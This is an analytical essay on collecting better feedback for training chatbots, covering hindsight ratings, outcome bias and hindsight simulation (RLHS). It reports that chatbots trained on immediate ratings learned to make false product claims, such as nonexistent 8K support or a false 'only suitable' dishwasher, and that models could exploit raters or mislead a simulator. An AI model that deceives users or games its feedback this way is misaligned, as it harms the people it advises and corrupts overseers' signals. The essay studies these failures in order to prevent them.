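Opinions within groups also moved closer together after the AI's mediation, which didn't happen when people exchanged views directly, and support for the majority's position grew. People may have come to understand each other better, but they may also have deferred to a fluent text presented as the group's opinion. The survey was given immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

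The Habermas Machine also learned from ratings of its own statements, so it could exploit raters much as a chatbot can, for example by writing statements too vague to offend anyone. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay on such tools, notes that researchers have tested relatively little how well they work. A safer way to collect ratings would be to have the AI summarise each side's reasons and then let the raters vote again.

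### Simulating the whole discussion

Having language models play all the raters would be cheaper still. Shao tried this with the 100 card-puzzle groups, giving each AI agent one real participant's first answer and letting the agents discuss it. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% reached full agreement. The simulated versions of those groups did so 85% of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 96% of the time in reasoning mode.

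The agents' agreement was also a poor sign that their answer was correct. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the same logic. In reasoning mode, nearly all the groups still agreed, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer. In the original puzzle, 91% of the reasoning-mode groups were unanimous even when the agents couldn't see each other's messages. Several copies of one model may have reached the same answer separately, which an observer could mistake for persuasion. In chat mode, hiding the messages cut agreement from 87% to 31%, so those agents did influence each other. These results come from one puzzle and mostly one model, though a smaller model from another family also agreed too often.

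Simulated experts did little better in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* by He, Zhou and colleagues (2026). Two experts labelled what tutors were doing in transcripts of tutoring sessions, then settled their disagreements through discussion. For 336 remarks on which the experts had first disagreed, the researchers gave each expert's label to a GPT-4o agent and had the two agents debate for up to ten rounds. The agents reached the experts' final label 52.1% of the time. Giving them personas based on the experts' doctoral theses didn't help, as they then reached it 47.6% of the time.

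If the experts usually settled on one of their two original labels, picking one of those labels at random would have done about as well as the simulated debates. The researchers counted unresolved debates as failures, but even among the debates without personas that reached a decision, only about 59% matched the experts. GPT-4o is an old model, so a company that wants to simulate discussion should repeat the test with a current one, on items its own raters have already discussed.

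He and colleagues had more success using models to choose which remarks experts should label. Six models applied an early version of the labelling guidelines. The experts then labelled remarks on which the models disagreed and wrote down their reasons, which another model used to rewrite the guidelines. Models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time with the new guidelines, and 57.8% of the time with guidelines the experts had developed over six months of weekly meetings. The experts already knew the task well when they wrote their explanations, so a company that skips the meetings may get worse explanations.

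## Rating after real outcomes are known

Raters who discuss a plan for paying off debts can share everything they know about it, but none of them knows whether it will work. The company can find out by asking the debtor again some months later. Collecting such a hindsight rating takes five steps:

1. The user rates the answer straight away, and the company stores the rating with the text.
2. The company waits until the user has probably acted. It can look for a sign, such as a booking confirmation, or choose a date by which the result should be clear.
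3. It shows the user the original question and answer, because people forget what they asked and which parts they relied on.
4. The user reports whether they followed the advice and what happened, then rates the answer again.
5. The company links the two ratings, so it can see how one person's view of one answer changed.

Asking whether the user followed the advice matters because someone who ignored it has no result to judge. If people who ignored the advice lower their ratings as much as people who followed it, the results probably didn't cause the drop.

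### Asking again two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension designed to collect such ratings in everyday life from users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. BITE uses a language model to check whether a conversation belongs to one of nine topics that often lead to action, such as shopping, travel or homework. If it does, the extension shows a pop-up where the user can rate the answer on five-point scales.

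BITE then monitors the user's Gmail for a related message. When it finds one, it shows the user the old exchange with a summary of what they did in between and asks whether they would now rate the exchange differently. Users can also share their browsing history from that period.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them (39%) received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

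| Dimension | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | .083 |

Trust fell by 0.38 points on average, and no other dimension changed significantly. Clarity missed significance even though all 29 changes went the same way, probably because the test compared people rather than conversations. A common approximation gives a p-value of exactly .068 when four people all move in one direction, so the 29 changes may have come from only four participants.

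The result for trust is also weak. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. The study also had no comparison group of users who rated the same answers again without new information. Random inconsistency wouldn't explain why 32 of the 40 changes in trust were downward, but taking part in the study might. One participant said that answering its questions so often had made her warier of the chatbot's flattery.

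The emails were a rough guide to whether anyone had acted. BITE matched an email to a conversation only if more than half of the different words in the two combined appeared in both. An email with 100 different words could never match a conversation with 400, because at most a quarter of their combined words could appear in both. Short booking confirmations would therefore often fail to match long conversations about the same trip. Homework also made up 69% of the captured conversations, and an email seldom shows how homework turned out.

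The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One woman confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described to her, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied. Another participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several papers and raised his rating for accuracy. A third followed a chatbot's recipe that had looked fine, but she needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than she expected. She hadn't rated that conversation through BITE.

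Of the three participants, only the one with the recipe had to try it to discover its faults. The other two learned something they could have looked up at the start. If most revisions are like theirs, a company would do better to give raters the facts immediately than to wait for outcomes.

### Users who had acted on the advice

A much larger study compared the approval of users who seemed to have acted on a chatbot's output with that of users in general. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that might disempower the user in one of three ways:

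- The chatbot might distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.
- It might replace the user's values, for example by pronouncing a partner "toxic".
- It might take over a personal decision or action, for example by writing every message in a romance.

Users gave all three kinds of conversation a thumbs up more often than average. Among conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted or made judgments against their own values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs, and often acted on them.

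A separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, which the researchers didn't select by rating, includes examples of these cases. Some people sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in elaborate plots and ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them still believed in the plots.

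These comparisons partly reflect how the researchers found the cases. They often recognised a harmful action because the user expressed regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give a thumbs up. They also recognised some false beliefs from grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". The study compared different conversations, so it can't show how often one person's approval turns to regret. Users who regretted a message but never told the chatbot would not appear among the regretful cases. Anthropic, which makes Claude, adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and that they tend to rate conversations that stand out.

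Even so, the false beliefs suggest a limit that more data wouldn't remove. A bad outcome lowers a rating only if the user recognises it as bad and connects it with the advice. Someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him may take a parked car as further proof that the chatbot was right.

Training on hindsight ratings would therefore remove the reward for only some exploitation. A chatbot would gain little from claiming that a television has 8K if buyers found out at home that it didn't. It could still gain from falsely claiming that the television uses less electricity than competing models, because few buyers measure that. Someone other than the user has to check such claims.

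### How knowing the result misleads

Even users who see the result clearly may judge the advice badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to students, told them how each had turned out, and asked them to judge the decision. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result added nothing to what they knew about the quality of the decision. They still showed outcome bias, rating the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when things had turned out well.

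The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people and again found that people rated decisions as better when the results were good.

Users of a chatbot usually know less than those students did, so a result should affect their rating a little. Suppose half of a chatbot's debt plans are good and work 70% of the time, and the other half are mediocre and work 60% of the time. A failure lowers the chance that a plan was one of the good ones from 50% to 43%, and a success raises it to 54%. A user who gives five stars after a success and one star after a failure is reacting far too strongly.

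This does less damage when a company averages many ratings. If every user rated that way, the good plans would average 3.8 stars and the mediocre ones 3.4, so the good plans would still rank higher.

Averaging doesn't help when the bad result is rare and terrible. Suppose a chatbot tells people to cancel their home insurance, and each year one home in 300 burns down. Almost everyone who follows the advice saves money and is pleased with it. A company that asks 200 of them a year later has about an even chance of finding nobody who had a fire. An insurance expert who read the advice on the first day would give a far more accurate rating than the customers.

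A related mistake is hindsight bias, in which people who know how something ended believe it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with accounts of historical events. People he had told the ending thought it more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A debtor who loses his job in March may feel in June that the chatbot should have predicted it.

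Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that hindsight bias and outcome bias independently affected how people judged decisions, although researchers had once thought that hindsight bias caused part of outcome bias. A company may therefore need a separate remedy for each. To counter hindsight bias, it can ask users at the start how likely the plan is to work, then show them that forecast before the second rating. To counter outcome bias, it can ask separately how things turned out and whether the advice was reasonable given what anyone could have known at the time.

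People may also defend their own choices. Someone who has spent £900 on a television has a reason to think well of it, and calling the advice bad means admitting he was wrong to follow it. Others may blame the chatbot for a plan they abandoned after a week. A company could test for both by showing the advice and its result to people who had no part in the decision and asking them to rate the advice. If users rate the same cases much higher than outsiders do, some of their approval may be self-defence, although users also know things about their own lives that outsiders don't.

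### Good grades now and worse grades later

Universities have long collected quick ratings of professors from students at the end of a course, but what the students learned matters most in the courses that follow. Comparing these ratings with students' later performance is normally difficult because keen students may choose certain professors.

Carrell and West avoided this problem in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010) by studying the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigned students to professors in required courses. Their data covered 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007, according to the blog post *Two Professors Try to Redefine Professor Quality* (2010).

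Professors whose students did well in the first mathematics course tended to have students who did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of more experienced professors tended to get lower grades at first and higher ones later. Across all subjects, higher student ratings went with higher grades in the current course but predicted grades in later courses poorly. In the published version of *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West conclude that professors who excel at raising current grades teach in ways that improve their ratings but harm their students' later work.

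One possible explanation is that some professors taught mainly what the first exam would test, while others spent time on ideas that only proved useful a year later.

The study covered only one military academy, and nobody was training the professors to maximise their ratings as a company trains a chatbot. It is still useful evidence because it randomly assigned thousands of students and measured real consequences. It also suggests that a company can choose the wrong outcome to reward. The first course grade was a real result, but a company that rewarded tutoring chatbots for raising it could have ended up with the tutors that left students least prepared.

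Asking the students again a year later might not have helped either. A student who struggles in second-year engineering may blame the engineering professor, or himself, and never think of the calculus teacher he liked. Here, the later grades are better evidence than the student's opinion of what caused them.

### The cost of luck

A single result says little about whether advice was good, so a company needs many of them. To compare two kinds of advice with success rates *a* and *b*, the approximate number of results needed for each is

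n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 7.85 reflects two common standards, a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If advice A succeeds 70% of the time and advice B 60%, each needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 results. If only 39% of conversations lead to a second rating, as in the BITE trial, the company has to start with about 905 conversations for each.

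| Success rates | Results needed for each | Conversations needed for each at 39% follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 231 |
| 70% and 60% | 353 | 905 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,374 | 3,521 |

Detecting a difference half as large costs roughly four times as much. The company should also assign the advice at random. Otherwise, A may look better only because people with smaller debts received it.

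RLHF doesn't need hundreds of results for every answer, because a reward model can learn from similar answers together. But luck still makes each comparison unreliable. If the company pairs one user who followed A with one who followed B, only A succeeds in 28% of pairs and only B in 18%. In the other 54%, both succeed or both fail. So when only one user succeeds, that user followed the worse advice nearly two times in five.

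More conversations reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct for people who don't respond. Suppose 1,000 people follow each kind of advice, and A works for 700 of them and B for 600. A's failures are mild, and 39% of its users respond whether it worked or not. B also hears from 39% of the people it helped, but from only 10% of those it failed, because its failures are bad enough to make people leave the service. The company receives reports of 273 successes and 117 failures for A, and 234 successes and 40 failures for B. A therefore appears to work 70% of the time and B 85%, even though A is better.

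A company can check for this by picking a random sample of the missing users and trying much harder to reach them, for example by phoning them and paying for their time. If they are less happy than those who answered at once, the ordinary follow-up ratings are too high.

Choosing when to ask for a rating involves a compromise. People may be able to judge a recipe after two days, but a debt plan may take six months. By then, the company may have replaced the chatbot that wrote the plan. The old ratings can still train a reward model, but they won't cover weaknesses that only the new chatbot has. A longer wait also leaves more time for illness, a pay rise or a broken boiler to affect the result. But if the company asks too early, it may reward a short-term result, like the first course grade.

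### Scoring the result without a rater

Sometimes a company can use the result itself instead of a second rating. This avoids outcome bias, hindsight bias and self-defence, because nobody has to judge the advice.

Forecasts are the simplest case. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to estimate the chances of events in politics, economics and business. They gave the model only news from before a cutoff date, had it state a probability, and scored that probability against what happened afterwards. The outcomes were already known, so training didn't have to wait for them.

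The score was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what happened. A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. Luck affects each score, but exaggerating lowers the average score over many forecasts. If an event has a 60% chance, forecasting 60% scores −0.67 on average, while forecasting 90% scores −0.98.

The model made four forecasts for each event, and training favored those that scored above the average of the four. Since all four concerned the same event, a surprising result couldn't make one event's forecasts look better than another's. Advice seldom allows such a comparison, because a debtor can follow only one plan and never learns how the others would have turned out.

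The researchers trained the model on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 others that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179, a reduction of 27%. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25, so the model was barely better than that before training. After training, it also had a lower error than a model about seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

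The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating such data, so an independent replication would be valuable. Another AI model decided what had happened in the training events, and the researchers discarded cases it couldn't settle with confidence. They tested only yes-or-no questions about events that the trained model couldn't influence.

The value of advice is often hard to express in one number. A company could score a debt plan by how much the user owes after six months, but a chatbot trained on that score might advise a user to sell the car he needs to visit his mother. If the company asks the user how the plan turned out instead, he can tell it that he can no longer visit her, although his answer may also reflect luck and hindsight.

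### Inferring the result from what users say

Many users will never fill in a follow-up form, but they often react in the conversation, such as by saying thanks, complaining, repeating the question or leaving. A company could use a model to infer from these reactions whether the answer worked.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how this can go wrong. A small language model attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts judged successful. In some runs the shop's own score determined success, and in others a separate model judged it from the user's reaction. The users were also simulated, and in the later experiments many of them were polite when the model failed.

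In one run, the shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the shopping model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The model that scored shoppers' reactions gave this reply its top score, so the shopping model trained on the failed attempt as though it were a success.

Three of five runs with this reader collapsed after the first night and ended with scores between 0 and 3 out of 100. In each, the reader had mistaken one to three polite give-ups for success. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, while runs that used the true result averaged 62. A mistaken lesson did so much damage because the model had few lessons to learn from that night.

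Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier reader. One of five new runs collapsed after learning from a single give-up. The other four scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. They had received only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for runs that used the true result, though Kongsilp didn't establish that this scarcity caused the decline.

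Reading users' reactions more accurately didn't help when the users were wrong. In a second test, models handled customer service for simulated travellers and shoppers who couldn't see whether the company's database had changed. One customer asked to cancel all their flights and warmly thanked the model, even though it hadn't completed the task. The reader correctly understood that the customer was satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as examples to learn from were failures.

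For the larger of the two models in this test, the share of tasks completed fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Training on the true results also lowered that share, from 23% to 13%, so false thanks probably weren't the only cause of the drop. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance.

These customers resemble the shopper who praised the chatbot before her television arrived. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, rather than what they say, but hasn't tested whether this works over long periods. The company would learn more from the shopper returning the television than it did from her thanks. But many people keep a disappointing product because returning it is a nuisance, and the company would count them as satisfied.

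## Rating after simulated outcomes

A company can have a world model predict what would follow from its AI's advice, show the rater that prediction and then ask for a rating. This helps when the real outcome would take too long to observe, as with pension advice that can't be judged for thirty years. It also helps when a real test would put people at risk, as with advice to cancel home insurance, which a company shouldn't let people follow just to learn the outcome.

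A simulation can also make comparisons that are impossible in real life. The same simulated debtor can follow two plans, with the same salary and the same broken boiler. It is easy to run each plan several hundred times, which averages out the effects of luck. But every run uses the same simulator, so if it overestimates how well debt plans work, more runs won't correct the error.

### From conversation to rating

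Liang and colleagues, who trained the chatbot that misled the television shopper, call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS. It has five steps:

1. A person, or a language model playing one, asks the chatbot for advice.
2. The person decides what to do, such as buying one of three televisions or none.
3. The world model predicts the outcome, for instance whether the chosen television has 8K.
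4. The rater, who now knows both the conversation and the outcome, judges the chatbot.
5. The company trains the chatbot on these judgments, through a reward model or with Direct Preference Optimization.

Ordinary RLHF goes straight from the conversation to the judgment.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer in training. It talked to the chatbots of two imaginary stores, made its choices and then picked the store that had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each of the two small models they trained.

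This works only if the simulated choice is realistic. If simulated customers are more suspicious than real ones, few of them will act on a false claim, so few bad purchases will follow and training will hardly penalize the claim. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user can look reasonable and still lack what a simulator needs to reproduce that user's behavior. The paper's remedy is to simulate the user with several models, compare the results with a real conversation and revise the description where they differ. A company could check simulated purchases against real ones in the same way.

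### Why persuasion stops paying

The case for RLHS rests on a comparison between two ways of estimating how well things will go. Count the steps after the conversation as 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let r₀, r₁, r₂ stand for how good each step is for the person. The value of everything up to step N is

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^N r_N

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.

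When the conversation ends, none of these steps has happened, so someone has to estimate U. In slightly simplified form, Liang and colleagues define two estimates:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ W(s) × U(s, z)

Each sum covers every possible state of the world *s*, such as "this television has 8K". *z* is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) is the average value of U if the world is in state *s* and the person acts on *z*. The foresight value weights each state by b(s | z), the probability the person gives it, while the hindsight value weights it by W(s), the probability from the world model.

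The chatbot's words influence U(s, z) in both formulas, because advice is supposed to affect what people do. They also affect how likely a good result seems, but only in the foresight value.

Suppose a television is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The world model, which doesn't take the conversation as input, gives the television a 10% chance of having 8K. A false claim that leaves the shopper 95% sure the television has 8K has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 but a hindsight value of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80.

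| What the chatbot writes | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim that leaves the shopper 95% sure, so she buys | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| A bolder false claim that leaves her 99% sure, so she buys | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| An honest answer, so she buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight would favor the bolder claim, while training on hindsight would favor honesty.

### Keeping the output away from the simulator

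The argument assumes that the output being rated does not influence the world model. If the world model is given the chatbot's claim that "this set has stunning 8K" and then predicts a delighted customer, the chatbot can raise its rating by misleading the world model instead of the shopper. When a language model serves as the world model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

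The simulator needs a record of what the user did, and often what the user said about their circumstances, such as an allergy. But users repeat what chatbots tell them, so a message like "great, I'll take the 8K one" would carry the chatbot's false claim into the simulation. It would be safer to pass on only the user's action and what the user wrote before the chatbot's first reply. If a company uses the chatbot's own model as the simulator, it should use a frozen copy, because training could otherwise change the simulator along with the chatbot.

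The company can test for leaks by keeping the user's action the same and changing the chatbot's wording. If customers who buy the same television do better in the simulation after a confident sales pitch than after a cautious one, the pitch is influencing the simulated outcome.

For some outputs, the simulator needs the text itself to predict the outcome. It can't predict how a family will react to a eulogy without the eulogy, for example. A chatbot could then learn to write eulogies that get a good reaction in the simulation but don't move the real family.

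In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also let the simulator read the answer, because they wanted to predict how advice might affect society. Their language model lists events that might follow from an answer, then events that might follow from those, and estimates how likely and serious each is. It then describes the effects on particular groups, such as small business owners, and the chatbot uses these descriptions to rewrite its answer.

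When GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and simulated the outcomes, the rewritten answers beat those from a debate among several models in 99% of comparisons on one safety benchmark. On another, they won 50% and lost 39%. These benchmarks test whether answers are safe, not whether the predicted events would happen. An answer that promises new jobs might well lead the simulator to predict new jobs. This risk is smaller than in RLHS because Sun and colleagues train the chatbot to prefer its rewritten answers and don't directly reward it for a favorable prediction.

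Even a simulator that never sees the output can be wrong. Liang and colleagues correctly argue that the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate errors that don't depend on what it writes, but it can still benefit from them. If the world model in the television example gave the set a 60% chance of having 8K, the false claim would have a hindsight value of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, higher than that of an honest answer. If the simulator overrates one product out of ten, training will gradually teach the chatbot to recommend that one.

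### How far ahead to simulate

A simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can distort a comparison between two versions of a chatbot. If the simulation covers steps 0 to N, the difference it finds between their average values is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible values of a single step. The formula adds up everything after step N, on the assumption that one chatbot's users get the best possible result at each of those steps and the other's get the worst.

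With γ = 0.9 and steps worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible difference between two chatbots is 2 / 0.1 = 20. If the simulation stops at step 10, the error can be as large as 0.9¹¹ × 20, or 6.28. Stopping at step 30 reduces the maximum error to 0.76.

The result for step 30 looks reassuring partly because a discount factor of 0.9 gives that step only 4% of the weight of step 0. If each step is a month, how a debt plan is going after two and a half years barely affects the total. With γ = 0.99, the later months matter much more. The largest possible difference rises to 200, and stopping at step 30 could leave an error of about 146.

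The limit also assumes that the simulated steps are right. Suppose instead that the simulator misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.1. In the worst case, it overrates one chatbot's users and underrates the other's at every step, which adds up to

2 × 0.1 × (1 − γ^(N+1)) / (1 − γ)

| Last simulated step, with γ = 0.9 | Largest error from stopping | Largest error from misjudged steps |
|---|---|---|
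| 10 | 6.28 | 1.37 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 1.92 |
| 100 | Less than 0.001 | 2.00 |

Past a certain point, improving the simulator helps more than simulating further ahead. The second column also makes the simulator look better than it is, because a mistake at one step often makes the next steps less accurate. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the debtor keeps his job in March, it will probably get April's repayments wrong too.

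### What the training did

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on the shopping task. They scored true utility as 1 if the customer bought a product with the required feature, −1 if the product lacked it and 0 if the customer bought nothing. In scenarios where price also mattered, the score for a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. They converted satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

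The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b, a small model they trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is commonly used for the last step of RLHF.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 stars out of five, yet customers would have done better to ignore that chatbot and buy nothing. The simulated customers were told to reserve five stars for clear and accurate information and to give one star for misleading information. They still rated the chatbot highly because they couldn't see that its information was false.

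Training on ratings given after simulated outcomes lowered the rating to about 3.8 stars and made the average purchase slightly worthwhile. Using the assistant's own model as the simulator worked almost as well, which supports the claim that the simulator doesn't need to be more capable than the assistant. But each scenario listed the products' features, so simulating how a purchase turned out required little forecasting.

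With immediate feedback, PPO produced a wider gap between ratings and utility than Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) did. This may be because DPO learned from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO let the chatbot keep trying new answers and find the ones that the reward model overrated.

The effects also extended beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues tested the trained models on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, without training them on anything like it. Training on immediate feedback had made the models less accurate than before, while training on simulated hindsight had made them more accurate. The version published in July 2026 added restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and RLHS again did better than ordinary RLHF.

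### What people made of the chatbots

Liang and colleagues also tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, such as "must have 8K resolution", asked one of the chatbots about three products and decided whether to buy one. After everyone rated the chatbot, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

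| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The study had 200 participants, but it was effectively smaller because it used only ten scenarios, with responses written in advance. The ten people who tried one chatbot in one scenario chose from the same prepared answers, but the significance tests seem to treat them as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios, and the other chatbot did so in none. If each false answer had been equally likely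 to come from either chatbot, the chance of all eight coming from the same one would have been less than 1%.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether the language model rated as people do. In ten scenarios from the training data, 30 people each compared two stores, and the majority choice matched the language model's in all ten. The model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the model chose much as shoppers would on this task, but a true match rate of 80% would still produce ten matches out of ten about one time in nine. The majority choices also don't show how much the 30 people disagreed.

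### Hindsight or just a specification sheet

The shoppers in these experiments learned whether a product had a feature they had asked for. Liang and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the system gives the rater "ground truth information about the outcome". But the shoppers never used the products, so they couldn't discover problems such as a television's annoying remote. They could have learned about the feature from a specification sheet before rating, so the experiments can't distinguish the benefit of hindsight from the benefit of having one more fact.

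A better test would have one group of raters rate immediately, a second rate with the specification sheet in front of them, and a third rate after a simulated purchase. If chatbots trained on the second and third groups' ratings were equally honest, the company could give raters the sheet instead of running the simulation. The simulation might still produce more honest chatbots, because it draws attention to the one fact that determines whether the purchase was good, which a shopper would otherwise have to find in a long sheet.

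The shoppers' hindsight was also incomplete, and one of the trained chatbots made a false claim that hindsight would not have exposed. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot told her that only the $950 model did. She bought it and would have found that the racks adjusted, but not that she could have saved $180 by buying the other model.

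Liang and colleagues describe this as a failure case in which the chatbot withheld information, but its claim that the product was "the only suitable one" was also false. The chatbot could still be rewarded for lying about the products the customer didn't buy, because hindsight had removed the reward only for lies about the one she bought.

The same gap affects people who take no action. In the study with people, anyone who bought nothing got no new information before the second rating. If a chatbot wrongly told a shopper that none of the products were suitable, the shopper's second rating might not reflect the mistake.

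Liang and colleagues also tried what they call oracle hindsight, where the rater sees all the outcome information instead of only part of it. This should reveal the cheaper dishwasher. Full information is easy to provide for three dishwashers, but for a debt plan it would require simulating all the plans the debtor didn't follow.

None of this shows that RLHS works for taste, values or results that take years to appear. A simulator can't predict whether a man will still like a poster in three weeks without guessing his taste, and his hindsight rating then depends largely on that guess. The theory also treats a person's preferences as fixed. That's reasonable for someone who wants 8K, but for advice to leave a marriage, the simulation's designers would have to decide whether the person before or after the divorce rates the advice. Liang and colleagues suggest that future versions should model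 individual users, since the same outcome can be good for one person and bad for another.

### When the simulator learns from comparisons

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found that training a good simulator on comparisons between predictions can distort its probabilities, even when every comparison is truthful. Comparisons are an appealing way to train a simulator because it's easier to say which of two predictions came closer to what happened than to say exactly how often a rare result follows from a piece of advice.

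Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, named in the title, to turn scores into predicted preferences. In this study, the predicted chance that one outcome beats another is the first outcome's probability divided by the sum of both outcomes' probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that people who put their savings into a friend's business double their money half the time and lose everything the other half. A judge sees two of three predictions, "doubled", "lost" and "money back", and picks the one closer to what happened. "Money back" beats "doubled" whenever the savings are lost, and beats "lost" whenever they double. So it wins half its comparisons, as do the other two. The formula fits these results perfectly by giving each outcome a probability of one third, even though nobody ever just gets their money back.

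Shi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot arm that pushes a small cube past an object it mustn't touch. A language model read a description of the push and gave probabilities for twelve outcomes, defined by where the cube ended up, whether it fell and whether there was contact. The researchers knew the right probabilities because they had run each push under all 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. On new layouts, the model's estimated chance of an accident was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

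The researchers then trained the model further on truthful comparisons. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 runs. More comparisons didn't help, because the probabilities that best fit the comparisons under the formula are wrong. The researchers had calculated before training that the best fit would put about 38 points on such outcomes.

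Some of the misplaced probability went to physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that falls off the table and ends up on it. When the researchers excluded those, about 29 points still went to outcomes that never occurred.

With the impossible outcomes included, the extra probability made the robot too cautious. It wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, compared with 1.7% before. Excluding those outcomes left its decisions only slightly worse on average. Resetting the threshold for refusing a push also removed most of the harm, but that requires knowing the true results, which the comparisons were meant to replace.

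The more worrying possibility for RLHS is a simulator that makes accidents look too rare. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether comparisons can cause this, but the savings example suggests they can. Suppose the money doubles nine times in ten and is lost one time in ten. If the judge compares every pair of outcomes equally often, the best-fitting probabilities are 81% for doubling the money, 16% for getting it back and 3% for losing it, although the true chance of losing it is 10%.

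Suppose doubling the money is worth 1 to the saver, getting it back is worth 0, and losing it is worth −20 because he would lose his home. Investing is really worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, but about 0.2 in the simulation. A chatbot trained on average ratings that followed the simulated results would learn to recommend the investment.

If raters saw only the most likely outcome, they would always see the savings double and never see anyone lose his home. That makes it a poor way to avoid this problem, even though the robot model still usually picked the right outcome after training.

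The formula caused the problem, and the comparisons themselves were usable. When the researchers used a formula that accounted for how the judge chose winners, training on the same comparisons put less than one percentage point of probability on outcomes that never occurred. This only works if the company knows exactly how its judges decide, which is realistic for a computer program but much less so for people. Training on actual results, as was done with the forecasting model in the previous section, also avoided the problem.

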